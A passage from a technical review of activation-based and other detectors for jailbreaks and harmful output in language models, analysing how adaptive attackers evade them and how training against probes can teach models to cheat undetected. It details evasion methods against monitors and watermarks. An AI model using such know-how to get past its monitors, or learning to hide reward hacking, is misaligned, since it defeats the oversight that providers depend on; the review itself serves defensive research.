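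An attacker can't follow the gradient of MTK's score because the ranks change in jumps. The team therefore used three smooth stand-ins for the score and tried each at nine weights relative to the goal of getting a harmful answer. The table gives the range over the nine weights for each stand-in on Llama-2.

| Stand-in for the score | Attack success | Recall | Joint evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to all the harmless prompts | 21–67% | 29–100% | 0–18% |
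| Closeness to the nearest harmless prompt | 0–75% | 75–100% | 0–19% |
| Closeness to harmless prompts relative to harmful ones | 54–72% | 71–95% | 3–18% |

Zhang and colleagues call the setting in the last row the strongest. They chose its stand-in because it most closely resembles MTK's score, but the middle row's stand-in did slightly better on both attack success (75% versus 72%) and joint evasion (19% versus 17%).

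The lowest recall, 29%, came with an attack success of only 21%. For that stand-in, recall and attack success were both lowest at the two heaviest weights on evasion. This is better evidence that evading the detector conflicts with succeeding at the attack than anything in the tests of RTV. The other two stand-ins don't show this pattern.

MTK's average recall over all 27 settings was 85%, but this includes seven in which it caught every prompt and the attack got a harmful answer at most 5% of the time. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) explains that evading a detector adds a condition for an attack to meet, so such failures may only reflect a poor balance between getting a harmful answer and evading the detector. Without the middle stand-in, which accounts for all seven settings, average recall was 80%.

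The figures are also imprecise. Most of the 27 recall values are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that many settings were tested on as few as 21 successful or attempted attacks. If the 76% on Llama-2 was 16 out of 21, the true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to 89%. Zhang and colleagues calculate the 17% joint evasion rate by multiplying two rates, so the true joint rate could be anywhere from zero to 24%.

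### Does watching several layers help?

Both teams attribute some of their detectors' robustness to consistency across layers. An attacker may be able to control the activations at one layer, but it is hard to also control how later layers transform them. This explanation is plausible, and it fits Bailey and colleagues' finding that covering more layers made evasion harder in their SQL experiment. But HiddenDetect also combined many layers, and its recall still fell to 4% or less.

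RTV's own results give only modest support. Against the attack that had broken JBShield, layer 18 alone caught 97.6% of prompts, layers 18 and 32 together caught 99.4%, and all three caught 100%. Using five tokens instead of one made a bigger difference, raising recall from 92.7% to 100%. None of these attacks tried to evade RTV, so the comparison doesn't show how much extra layers would help against one that did.

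More direct evidence comes from Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), an earlier detector of backdoors in image classifiers that works much like MTK. At each layer, TED ranks the training images by distance from the new image and records the rank of the nearest one in the predicted class. An anomaly detector then checks the sequence of ranks. In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested TED against attackers who had poisoned the training data to try to make triggered images look ordinary inside the network. One member of the team also worked on MTK.

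TED's recall against two such attacks on CIFAR-10 was about 57% and 70%, calculated from the published precision and F1 scores. On a dataset of traffic signs, it was 96% for one attack and 45% for the other. Mo and colleagues attribute this partly to TED's use of a single definition of "normal" for all classes, which meant a malicious image could look normal by resembling any of them. They fitted a separate anomaly detector for each class and gave more weight to the layers that separated the classes best. Recall rose to between 91% and nearly 100%.

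These attackers controlled the training data, which a jailbreaker does not, so their numbers don't apply to MTK. But the attacks show that a sequence of ranks across layers isn't robust in itself. MTK may have a similar weakness, because its harmless prompts include both general instructions and innocent questions that sound alarming, and a single anomaly detector has to treat them all as normal.

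Ranks can also be unstable. *TED++* (2025) argues that TED's ranks become unreliable when activations have many entries, because the distances between activations become nearly equal. For example, if activations had 4,096 independent entries with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two activations would average about 90.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. The order of 1,600 reference prompts would depend on differences of around 1%. The entries of real activations are far from independent, so the effect on MTK is probably smaller, but a small change in an activation could still shift its rank a lot.

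### A score without a gradient

Zhang and colleagues also point out that an attacker can't optimise MTK's score directly. As with gradient masking in image classifiers, this may make the usual search fail without making MTK any more robust.

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, an image classifier from 2018, looks up an image's nearest neighbours at every layer and treats the image as suspect if those neighbours belong to different classes. Its designers attacked it adaptively with little success. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt it for handwritten digits and repeated that attack, which lowered its accuracy from 98.8% to 88.9%. They then designed an attack that worked around the lookup's lack of a gradient, and accuracy fell to 17.4% with the same limit on changes to the image.

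Sitawarin and Wagner found that the classifier's measure of suspicion missed attacks even though they hadn't designed the attack to evade it. A threshold strict enough to cut accuracy on ordinary digits to 91% still let through 28% of the successful attacks.

MTK's test is open to the same doubt because all three attacks targeted stand-ins for its score. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes an image detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers. Each of that detector's two scores was generally most vulnerable to an attack aimed directly at it. It would be useful to also test MTK with an attack that uses no gradients and checks candidates against the real score. If that attack did better than the other three, the score's lack of a gradient would be hiding a weakness.

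This objection doesn't apply to RTV, because its score is smooth. Gradients are only a rough guide when an attacker has to choose whole tokens, but that is true of every detector attacked through text.

### Waiting for an independent test

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published an adaptive test of RTV or MTK. RTV has been tested on only one model, Llama-3-8B. Tehabsim and colleagues independently tested MTK against ordinary jailbreaks and found large gaps in its recall and many more false alarms on real users' prompts.

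Those ordinary jailbreaks matter for adaptive attacks too, because an adaptive adversary can choose an existing attack as well as construct a new one. RTV missed 21 of the 50 fluent jailbreaks written by a language model, and on Llama-3, MTK missed nearly every prompt from one published family. Some of these prompts may not have produced harmful answers, but where they do, an attacker who knows which family a detector misses can evade it with no more effort than an ordinary jailbreak takes.

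## Can a trained detector be made costly to evade?

Unlike a fixed formula, a trained detector can be retrained on attacks it missed. Designers have also tried training the monitored model so that its harmful activity is easier to detect, and building a secret key into the detector. These remedies can make evasion harder, but nobody has shown that any of them stops an attacker with full access to the detector.

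### Retraining on past attacks

In repeated retraining, the attacker and the defender take turns. The attacker looks for inputs that get a harmful answer past the current probe. The defender labels those inputs as harmful, adds them to the training data and trains a new probe. If harmful activations took only a few forms, the defender would soon have examples of them all.

In Bailey and colleagues' study, none of the probes trained over more than 70 rounds withstood the next attack. Each new probe caught every earlier attack, so the probes had enough capacity to learn the attacks they were trained on. The study found no clear sign that the defender was making progress, though many more rounds might still have exhausted the attacker's options.

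A probe can learn every old attack and still miss a new one. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent entries, a probe that read the right direction caught 95% of harmful requests. Suppose each new attack shifts the activations by the same amount, but in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 70 rounds, the defender needs 70 probes and must raise all their thresholds to keep the total false-positive rate at 1%, which cuts recall on each old attack to about 65%. No probe reads the other 4,026 directions. Whether any of them can carry harmful behaviour depends on the model, but the 70 rounds suggest that many can.

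This is weaker evidence about a limited attacker, because Bailey and colleagues' attacker had the latest probe in every round and could set the model's numerical inputs directly. An outsider without access to the deployed probe has to prepare the attack against a copy or an older version, and an attack that the provider has already found will probably fail if reused. Retraining is therefore an obstacle for people who copy published jailbreaks.

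In another respect, the test favored the defender by providing every successful attack as training data. Aremu and colleagues point out that a real provider never observes the misuse that evades its monitor, so it can't fix the gap afterwards. Unless users report the missed attacks or another detector catches them, the new training data will consist mostly of attacks that the old probe could already detect.

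The probes in this contest also read only the prompt. Probes that read the response are harder to evade, and repeated retraining might work better with them.

### Training the model to be easier to monitor

Obfuscated adversarial training leaves the probe alone and changes the model. The defender trains a probe $D$ and freezes it, searches for inputs that fool it, and then updates the model's weights $\theta$ so that the same probe classifies those inputs correctly. In outline, the defender is trying to solve

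$$\min_\theta \; \max_{a} \; \left[-\log D\big(h_\theta(a(x))\big)\right],$$

where $a(x)$ is an attacked version of a harmful request $x$, $h_\theta$ gives the model's activations, and $D$ is the probability of harm that the probe reports. The inner maximum stands for the best possible attack. In practice the defender has only the attacks that a search happens to find, so the model may learn to resist that search and remain vulnerable to a better one.

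Bailey and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with a logistic-regression probe. Against the ordinary model, a white-box attacker needed about ten minutes on one GPU to reduce the probe's recall to zero while getting harmful output 95% of the time. After the training, an attack that took about ten hours also reduced recall to zero but got harmful output only 35% of the time.

The attack took 64 times as many steps, but at $3 an hour for a rented GPU, its cost rose only from about 50 cents to $30. The attacker would pay this only once, because a single attack worked on many requests. The experiment doesn't show how much harder the training makes evasion for someone who can only type text.

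A 2026 follow-up tested two smaller models, the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, after the same kind of training. Each had six linear probes applied to the response, with thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless examples. The probes caught every response when the attacker ignored them. The table shows the results when a white-box attacker took them into account. Effort is measured in multiples of the shortest attack, and harmfulness is graded automatically from 0 to 1.

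| Attacker's effort | 1B: recall | 1B: harmfulness | 3B: recall | 3B: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 22% | 0.68 | 62% | 0.77 |
| 2× | 2% | 0.73 | 35% | 0.76 |
| 4× | 0% | 0.77 | 13% | 0.76 |
| 8× | 0% | 0.81 | 0% | 0.81 |

More effort made the attacks harder to detect without making the answers less harmful. At the highest effort, attacks that ignored the probes scored 0.85, so evading the probes lowered the attacker's score by only about 0.05.

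The follow-up also found components in both models whose output pointed roughly along the probes' direction. Removing that part of the output lowered the probes' scores, so these components contributed to detection. Stronger attacks overwhelmed or suppressed the signal but did not reverse it. In the smaller model, attacks on harmless prompts also strengthened the signal, so it may partly reflect unusual inputs in general.

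These results come from one trained model of each size, with no matching model without the training, so it is unclear how much resistance the training added or whether it created the helpful components. The 60 test cases per model came from just 20 harmful prompts, so even with no detections, the true recall could be as high as about 14%. The follow-up shows that these two models failed against a strong attacker, but not that the method always fails.

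### Making a disguised request look like a plain one

Another way to train the model doesn't involve a detector. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, used pairs of prompts: a plain harmful request $x$ and a jailbreak $x'$ that disguises it. They trained the model so that its activations on $x'$ matched the original model's activations on $x$:

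$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{l}\sum_{t} \left\lVert h_{\theta}(x')_{l,t} - h_{\theta_0}(x)_{l,t} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, and the sums cover every layer $l$ and every token $t$ in the ending that both prompts share. This ending is usually about six tokens long and consists of the markers that end the user's message and open the model's reply, including the start of its written reasoning. The disguise can change everything before the shared ending, but the model learns to have the same internal state at those tokens as if the user had asked plainly. If it refuses the plain request, it should then refuse the disguised one.

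The researchers applied consistency training to five reasoning models (models that write out their reasoning before answering), using about 100 such pairs and 100 harmless prompts for each. They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attackers succeeded nearly every time against the undefended models, but almost never against three of the five after consistency training. General knowledge scores fell by a few points.

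The method also reduced prompt injection, but less reliably. On GPT-OSS-20B, one set of fixed injections succeeded 4% of the time against a model trained on outputs and 30% against one trained on activations. But adaptive attacks succeeded 57% of the time after output training and 37% after activation training. Neither method was robust on Gemma-4-E4B. On Phi-4-reasoning, output training was more robust but reduced the model's ordinary performance.

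Shah and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, not whether a detector caught them, and their attacker had no detector to evade. The mechanism does suggest a benefit for detectors, though. If a probe's direction $w$ has length 1, then

$$\left| w^\top h(x') - w^\top h(x) \right| \le \left\lVert h(x') - h(x) \right\rVert.$$

Suppose the plain request scores 6 and the threshold is 2.33. The probe will also flag the disguised version if its activation is less than 3.67 away from the plain request's. If the activations have 4,096 entries and each entry differs by 0.05, the distance is 3.2, so the probe is certain to flag the disguised version. If each entry differs by 0.1, the distance is 6.4 and the probe may miss it. An adaptive attacker would look for prompts where the two activations are far apart, and nobody has measured how often a probe would miss those prompts.

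For prompt injection, the same training could make detection harder. The plain prompt in each pair is a harmless prompt without the injection, so the model learns to represent an injected prompt like a harmless one at the tokens that many detectors read. This is fine if the model also ignores the injection, but if a new injection still changes the model's behavior, a detector reading those tokens may have less evidence of the injection than before.

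### A secret direction

An attacker can rediscover a probe's direction by training a similar probe. Activation watermarking, proposed by Aremu and colleagues, therefore replaces that direction with a random one that only the provider knows.

The provider first uses a secret key to draw a random vector $w_l$ for each of several layers. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016, so a guess at the key reveals almost nothing about it.

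The random direction initially has nothing to do with harm, so the provider fine-tunes the model to create a connection. For each token $t$ of a response, let $c_t$ be the cosine similarity between the activation and the secret vector, added up over the chosen layers. Fine-tuning minimises

$$\sum_t \left[\mathrm{KL}_t - y\,\lambda\, u_t\, c_t\right],$$

where $y$ is 1 for harmful responses and −1 for harmless ones. This pulls activations towards the secret direction during harmful responses and away from it during harmless ones. $\mathrm{KL}_t$ measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from the original model's, so including it discourages changes to the answers themselves. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the watermark. The weight $u_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the labelled stretch, because harmful responses tend to become more explicit as they go on.

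To score a new response, the provider averages $c_t$ over its tokens, again giving later ones more weight. If four tokens have similarities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 and weights in the ratio 1:2:3:4, the score is

$$\frac{1(0) + 2(0.1) + 3(0.3) + 4(0.4)}{10} = 0.27,$$

compared with an unweighted mean of 0.2. As with other detectors, the provider sets the threshold on separate harmless data.

### How well the watermark worked

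Aremu and colleagues tested the watermark on Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with two open guard models and a probe trained on the same data and layers. The table shows each detector's evasion rate, which is the share of harmful responses it missed at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Attack | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard | Probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| Nested fiction | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
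| Translation | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| Automated search, ignoring the detector | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |
| Automated search, using a substitute detector | 85% | 79% | 93% | 37% |

In the adaptive test (last row), the attacker could not query the real detector but could use a substitute: a smaller guard model, an independently trained probe or a watermark with a different key. At least 79% of harmful responses evaded each of the older detectors, compared with 37% for the watermark. Against the probe, the substitute raised evasion from 75% to 93%, as expected if both probes had found much the same direction.

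The watermark also had the lowest evasion rate in three of the four non-adaptive tests. The exception was fixed templates, where the ordinary probe missed 33% of harmful responses and the watermark missed 46%. Both detectors missed most responses to two of the other attacks.

The 37% figure probably overstates the protection, because ordinary automated attacks evaded the watermark 68% of the time. An attacker who knew about the watermark could therefore do better by ignoring it. Aremu and colleagues attribute the drop to attacks on one key not working against another. That would explain why a substitute doesn't help, but it doesn't explain why using one makes the attack so much worse. Perhaps the adaptive search found requests that led to more explicit answers. The comparison is also rough, since the two figures may cover different sets of responses.

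If informed attackers choose whichever version of the automated attack works better, the evasion rates become 90% for Llama Guard, 88% for Qwen3Guard, 93% for the probe and 68% for the watermark. The watermark still has the highest recall, at 32% compared with 7% to 12% for the others, but its lead is much smaller than in the adaptive row.

The probe comparison doesn't isolate the value of secrecy either, because the watermark differs from the probe both in having a key and in using a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning might account for some of the improvement on ordinary attacks even if the direction were publicly known. A version with a public key would be a useful control.

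### What has to stay secret

The test assumes that the attacker never sees the detector's score or verdict. If 37% of harmful responses evade the watermark and the attempts are independent, an attacker who could see the verdicts would need fewer than three attempts, on average, to find a response that evades it. The watermark is therefore better suited to a provider that logs alarms silently than to one that blocks flagged responses at once, because blocking reveals the verdict.

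The fine-tuned weights also have to stay private. The attacker in the test never had them, and someone who did could probably train a probe that recovers the secret direction. If the key leaks, the provider can choose another, but it has to fine-tune the model again.

Attackers can test prompts against several substitute keys before sending any to the provider. Aremu and colleagues tested 1,000 candidate prompts against four such keys, and 16 evaded all four. Six of those 16 also evaded a fifth key. Aremu and colleagues report this as a 0.6% success rate, but that rate counts the 984 candidates that the attacker would discard and the provider would never see. Of the 16 prompts the attacker would send, 37.5% got through, with a confidence interval from 18% to 61%.

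A detector with modest recall can still be useful against someone who needs many harmful answers. If each answer independently had a 37% chance of evading detection, the chance that five in a row would evade it is 0.7%. However, Aremu and colleagues suspect that some responses barely activate the watermark under any key. An attacker who found one such type of response could evade detection repeatedly.

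The fine-tuning had a small effect on ordinary performance, changing scores on seven benchmarks by between +0.1 and −2.2 percentage points, with the largest drop in programming. Narrow targets may be easier to watermark than harm in general. In a separate test with 20 invented people or organisations, each with its own secret direction, the detector caught 80% of disclosures at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

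### Do these remedies require a trained detector?

Most defenses that make evasion harder don't require a trained detector. Activation consistency training uses no detector. Bailey and colleagues note that obfuscated adversarial training could use an anomaly detector instead of a probe, though they tested only a probe. Unsupervised detectors can also cover more tokens and layers. MTK and RTV already combine several layers, and an anomaly detector can be applied to the response as well as the prompt.

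Unsupervised detectors can also use randomness, as did the dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner tested on images. A provider could similarly keep secret which layers an anomaly detector reads. There are 201,376 ways to choose 5 layers out of 32.

Hiding that choice helps only if the attacker can't evade the detector at every layer. If an attack goes undetected at 16 of the 32 layers, there is a 2% chance that those 16 include all five secret layers. The chance rises to 71% at 30 layers and 100% at all 32. Reading every layer would expose the first two attacks without any secret, provided the threshold stayed low enough, so keeping the choice of layers secret mainly saves computation.

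The watermark is different because fine-tuning creates a new signal in a direction the attacker doesn't know. The detector itself is a fixed formula with a random vector in it, and the provider uses the labels to train the model. Without labelled harmful responses, a provider could try fine-tuning only on harmless responses and flagging any response that lacked the mark, but the model might put the mark on everything.

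Retraining on past attacks is the one remedy that inherently needs labelled attacks, so only trained detectors can use it. It helps against repeated attacks, but in the only long contest so far it gave no lasting protection against new ones.

### When training rewards evasion

A developer who uses a detector's alarms as a training signal can accidentally train the model to evade the detector. This differs from an outside attack, which changes only the prompt, because training changes the model itself.

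Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for passing a test by cheating and an average of 0.7 for honest work, and loses $c$ whenever a probe raises an alarm. If the probe's recall is $r$, cheating earns $1 - cr$ on average, which is more than honest work earns when

$$r < \frac{0.3}{c}.$$

With $c = 1$ and 90% recall, cheating earns only 0.1, so training discourages it. But if the model comes across a way of cheating that the probe catches only 5% of the time, it earns 0.95 and training reinforces it. Tripling the penalty lowers the break-even recall from 30% to 10%, so training reinforces fewer kinds of cheating, but those it still reinforces are harder to detect.

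A model trained against a probe can learn to evade it without knowing about the probe or intending to deceive. A million training episodes supply a million verdicts from the detector, and the watermark's threat model rules out this kind of feedback. A secret key would offer little protection, because the reward would reveal which behaviour the detector misses. *RL-Obfuscation* showed that models can learn to evade a probe in this way. Bailey and colleagues also found that someone who trains a model to hide a behaviour can defeat detectors that the defender fits afterwards.

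Developers can avoid much of this pressure by keeping alarms out of the training reward, an option they don't have against outside attackers. OpenAI's October 2026 account of its monitoring system describes the activation probes and includes a section on "Monitoring agents without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion". The basic reason for separating monitoring from training is that once a model has trained against the monitor, a falling alarm rate could mean less misbehaviour or only less visible misbehaviour.

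The same concern applies to written reasoning. OpenAI aims not to grade its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, although it has sometimes done so by accident. It found the evidence from those incidents fairly reassuring, but still expects that enough such grading would make reasoning harder to monitor.

Models can become harder to monitor even without direct penalties. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over their written reasoning. Better pretraining and some architectural changes also help models solve problems without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI calls these metrics imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The work covers only text, so it doesn't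 show that activations will also become harder to read. But if written reasoning is harder to monitor, a working probe is more valuable, and spoiling it by training against it is a greater loss.

Developers can also create some pressure by using alarms to choose between models. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a model that cheats, and a probe detects 90% of those models without any false alarms. Discarding every flagged model cuts the share of cheating models from 20% to about 2.4%, but the probe can't detect any of the cheating models that remain. Testing the remaining models with a newly trained probe may not help much if it finds the same direction, so the developer needs another kind of evidence.

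Obfuscated adversarial training and watermarking also use a detector to train the model, but they reward the model for making harm visible. This avoids giving it an incentive to hide harm, at least during that stage of training. Later training could still weaken the signal if it changes how the model represents harm. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, this kind of change weakened some deception detectors even without a penalty. A provider would have to retest the detector after every model update.

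## What is gained by combining different detectors?

No detector of either kind has reliably withstood an attacker who knows how it works, so providers often run several at once, hoping that a prompt that gets past one will set off another. How much this helps depends on how often the detectors miss the same attacks, and on whether an attacker can find prompts that they all miss.

### How often two detectors miss together

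Suppose one detector misses a share $p_1$ of attacks and another misses $p_2$. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. This follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of two yes-or-no variables is the chance that both are 1 minus the product of their separate chances, and dividing it by the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$, gives $\rho$.

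If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, 4% of attacks get past both. If the correlation $\rho$ between their misses is 0.6, the share rises to 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6%. That is more than three times as many, but still fewer than the 20% that get past a single detector.

The correlation can reach 1 only if the two detectors miss equally often. If one misses 20% and the other 50%, at most 20% can get past both, which limits $\rho$ to 0.5. A low correlation may therefore mean only that one detector is much better than the other.

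The same formula applies to false alarms. If two detectors each flag 1% of harmless inputs and their false alarms are independent, both will flag the same 0.01% of inputs, and at least one will flag 1.99%. When $\rho$ is 0.6, these figures become about 0.6% and 1.4%. Ideally, two combined detectors would therefore miss different attacks but flag the same harmless inputs.

### Any alarm, all alarms or one after the other

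A provider can raise an alarm if any detector fires, only if all of them fire, or if their average score exceeds a threshold. In a cascade, a detector that needs little compute screens every case and passes only the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive detector, which makes the final decision. A simple cascade raises an alarm only if both detectors fire, so an attacker only has to evade the first.

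To compare the rules fairly, the table sets each one to 1% false positives overall. It assumes two detectors with independent scores, each following a standard normal distribution on harmless inputs. Ordinary attacks raise both average scores by 3.17, so either detector alone catches 80% of them at 1% false positives. The last column is for an attacker who makes one detector's score look exactly like that of a harmless input and leaves the other score unchanged.

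| Rule | Harmless inputs each detector flags | Ordinary attacks missed | Attacks missed if one detector is evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 20% | 99% |
| Alarm if any fires | 0.5% | 8% | 28% |
| Alarm if all fire, or a cascade | 10% | 6% | 90% |
| Alarm if the average is high | not applicable | 2% | 53% |

The "any" rule is the worst of the three combinations against ordinary attacks, but by far the best once an attacker evades one detector. A designer who chose a rule by testing on known attacks would therefore pick one that is much easier to break.

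The gain also depends on the detectors making independent errors. If their misses had a correlation of 0.6 while their false alarms stayed independent, the "any" rule would miss about 20% of ordinary attacks, no better than one detector alone.

JBShield failed in this way: the attack in *Revisiting JBShield* silenced it by lowering just one of its two scores.

### When requiring agreement makes sense

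The "all" rule is useful when false alarms are the main problem and nobody is trying to evade the detectors. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". One monitor used features from a sparse autoencoder to detect which name the model was about to predict. The other was a hand-written rule that picked the name appearing only once.

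The autoencoder monitor and the hand-written rule both caught every case. The autoencoder raised false alarms on 1% of familiar prompts, 3% of prompts with unfamiliar content and 4% of reworded prompts, while the rule raised none. Requiring both to fire (the "all" combination) removed the false alarms. Accepting an alarm from either caught no more cases, because neither monitor had missed any. Munigety describes the "all" combination as strictly better than either monitor alone, but the rule had the same perfect results by itself.

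A second test assumed that the rule would fail 5% of the time on real traffic, and compared the combinations by their expected cost per query:

$$\text{cost} = e\,m\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-e)\,f\,c_{\text{alarm}}$$

When 2% of queries had errors, each miss cost \$50 and each false alarm cost \$0.42, the autoencoder monitor on its own was cheapest, at about \$9 per 1,000 queries. The "all" rule caught at most 94% of errors, so its misses alone would have cost at least \$60 per 1,000 queries. When 20% of queries had errors, the "any" rule was cheapest.

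Munigety also concludes that the "all" rule is better when misses are much worse than false alarms, but the formula implies the opposite. Giving misses more weight has the same effect on the comparison as making errors more common, and both favour the rule with fewer misses.

### False alarms add up

The "any" rule needs strict thresholds to keep total false alarms down, and these thresholds may produce more false alarms on real traffic than intended. Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds of MTK and a linear probe to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions. On real users' prompts to Llama-2, MTK flagged 24% and the probe 20%.

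A provider running both detectors under the "any" rule, which flags a prompt if either detector does, would have expected to flag at most 10% of harmless prompts. The actual rate would have been between 24% and 43%, or 39% if the false alarms were independent. Calibrating on real traffic would fix this, but it would raise the thresholds and let more attacks through.

### Why independence on ordinary attacks is not enough

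The correlation $\rho$ describes a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker doesn't draw prompts at random from that collection, and needs only one prompt that every detector misses.

If 4% of candidate prompts get past both detectors and the attacker can see which ones do, the attacker needs 25 attempts on average to find one. At 13.6%, it takes about seven. A third independent detector that also misses 20% would raise the average from 25 to 125. This is a gain against a person typing prompts by hand, but an automated search can easily try several hundred. A search guided by the detectors' scores should need fewer attempts than random guessing.

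Engineers have long used similar formulas for backup components in machines. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that these formulas assume a fixed source of faults, whereas an attacker can look for whatever the components have in common.

Research on images shows that combining independent detectors can add little protection. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three detectors for CIFAR-10 photographs under the "any" rule, which flags an image if any detector does. Two were trained networks, one reading the image and the other reading activations. The third was the unsupervised density estimate that Carlini and Wagner also tested, so the study directly tests mixing trained and unsupervised detectors.

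An attacker who knew all three detectors could evade them together with an average distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for a classifier with no detector. This was about 60% more distortion, but still too little for people to see.

He et al. suggest that the combination added little because attacks on one detector often fooled the others. The table shows how often this happened.

| Attack built against | Fooled the image network | Fooled the activation network | Fooled the density estimate |
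|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Activation network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density estimate | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Attacks on the trained networks nearly always fooled the density estimate too, but attacks on the density estimate seldom fooled the trained networks. Bailey and colleagues found the opposite on language models. The density estimate may simply have been weak, since Carlini and Wagner found that it usually rated adversarial CIFAR-10 images as more ordinary than the originals.

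The last row matters more for combining detectors. Each trained network caught about four in five of the attacks built against the density estimate, so a provider might reasonably have expected the mixture to protect well. But the attacker could aim at all three detectors from the start, rather than relying on an attack on one to fool the others.

Detectors designed to complement each other did little better. Feature squeezing compares a classifier's outputs on an image and on two simplified copies of it, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. One copy has fewer colours, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other is smoothed, which removes large changes to a few. On handwritten digits, evading the combination took an average distortion of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone.

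On CIFAR-10, fooling the combination took less distortion than fooling colour reduction alone (0.60 compared with 0.95), probably because the attack on colour reduction hadn't found the smallest changes that would work. The altered photographs also produced less disagreement between the copies than ordinary photographs did, so lowering the threshold would have flagged many ordinary photographs before it caught the altered ones.

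Text is harder to search than pixels, so a combination of detectors might cost someone attacking a language model more.

### Seven safeguards around one language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this on Vicuna-7B. Besides the likelihood filter, the token-anomaly statistic, two probes and a guard model, their stack had two safeguards that changed how the model answered. One was a system prompt that encouraged refusal. The other made four copies of the user's prompt with 10% of the characters altered, and returned an answer that agreed with the majority on whether to refuse.

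They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, and repeated everything three times with different random seeds. An attack counted as a success if it got past the safeguard and a grader judged the answer harmful. They then measured three quantities that people often confuse:

- how far the safeguards share vulnerable requests, when the attacker may use a different prompt against each safeguard
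- how often the safeguards fail on the same prompt
- how often an attack on the whole assembled stack succeeds.

The formula for joint misses assumes that both detectors see the same input, so it applies only to the second quantity. The third quantity is the only one that measures what a provider would face.

#### A correlation of 0.62 with no safeguards

The correlations mean little without a control. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguards and compared which requests succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.62, even though there were no detectors whose similarities could explain it.

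This can happen because some requests are easier than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on half of the requests and 10% of the time on the other half, so its overall success rate is 50%. Two separate runs both succeed on (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% of requests, compared with the 25% expected from the overall rate alone. Their outcomes have a correlation of 0.64 across requests, although the runs are independent for each request.

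For the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs exceeded the control (two attacks on an unprotected model) by at most 0.026, but the control's three estimates differed by up to 0.094, so no pair clearly shared more vulnerable requests than the control did. After adjusting for how easily each request succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

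Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. These low correlations aren't good evidence that the guard model complements the other detectors, because it blocked nearly everything and its decisions therefore varied little.

The grader's mistakes don't seem to explain the result. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Using those labels where available lowered the control to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

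#### The same prompt, seen by every safeguard

To measure whether the safeguards failed on the same prompts, the team tested each one on the same 800 prompts, 100 from each of the seven searches against a safeguard and 100 from the search against the unprotected model. Results for the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1.

The two detectors had a correlation of 1 with each other because neither blocked any prompts, so the correlation doesn't show that they share a blind spot. The outcome was always what Vicuna did by itself, so both detectors also had a correlation of 1 with using no safeguard. The middle-layer probe blocked 30 of the 800 prompts and the token-anomaly statistic blocked 7, so they were nearly as ineffective.

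Blocking many prompts doesn't guarantee protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, and the results with the probe still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model.

#### Attacking the whole stack

The table shows the success rate when the attacker targeted each combination as a whole. The prediction is the share of requests that succeeded against every detector in the combination when each was tested separately. The last column gives the success rate against the most protective detector alone.

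| Combination | Measured | Predicted | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Middle-layer and early-layer probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and altered copies | 66% | 59% | 65% |
| Six members, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| All seven members | 2% | 2% | 3% |

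No pair did better than the better of its two detectors. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards, so the first three pairs gave no measurable protection. However, only the two larger stacks combined probes with unsupervised detectors, and none of the pairs did.

The stack of six safeguards of several kinds let through 57.3% of attacks, about seven percentage points fewer than the 64.7% let through by its best member, which alters copies of the prompt. Even this gain is uncertain, because each figure comes from 300 attempts and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (51–62% and 59–70%).

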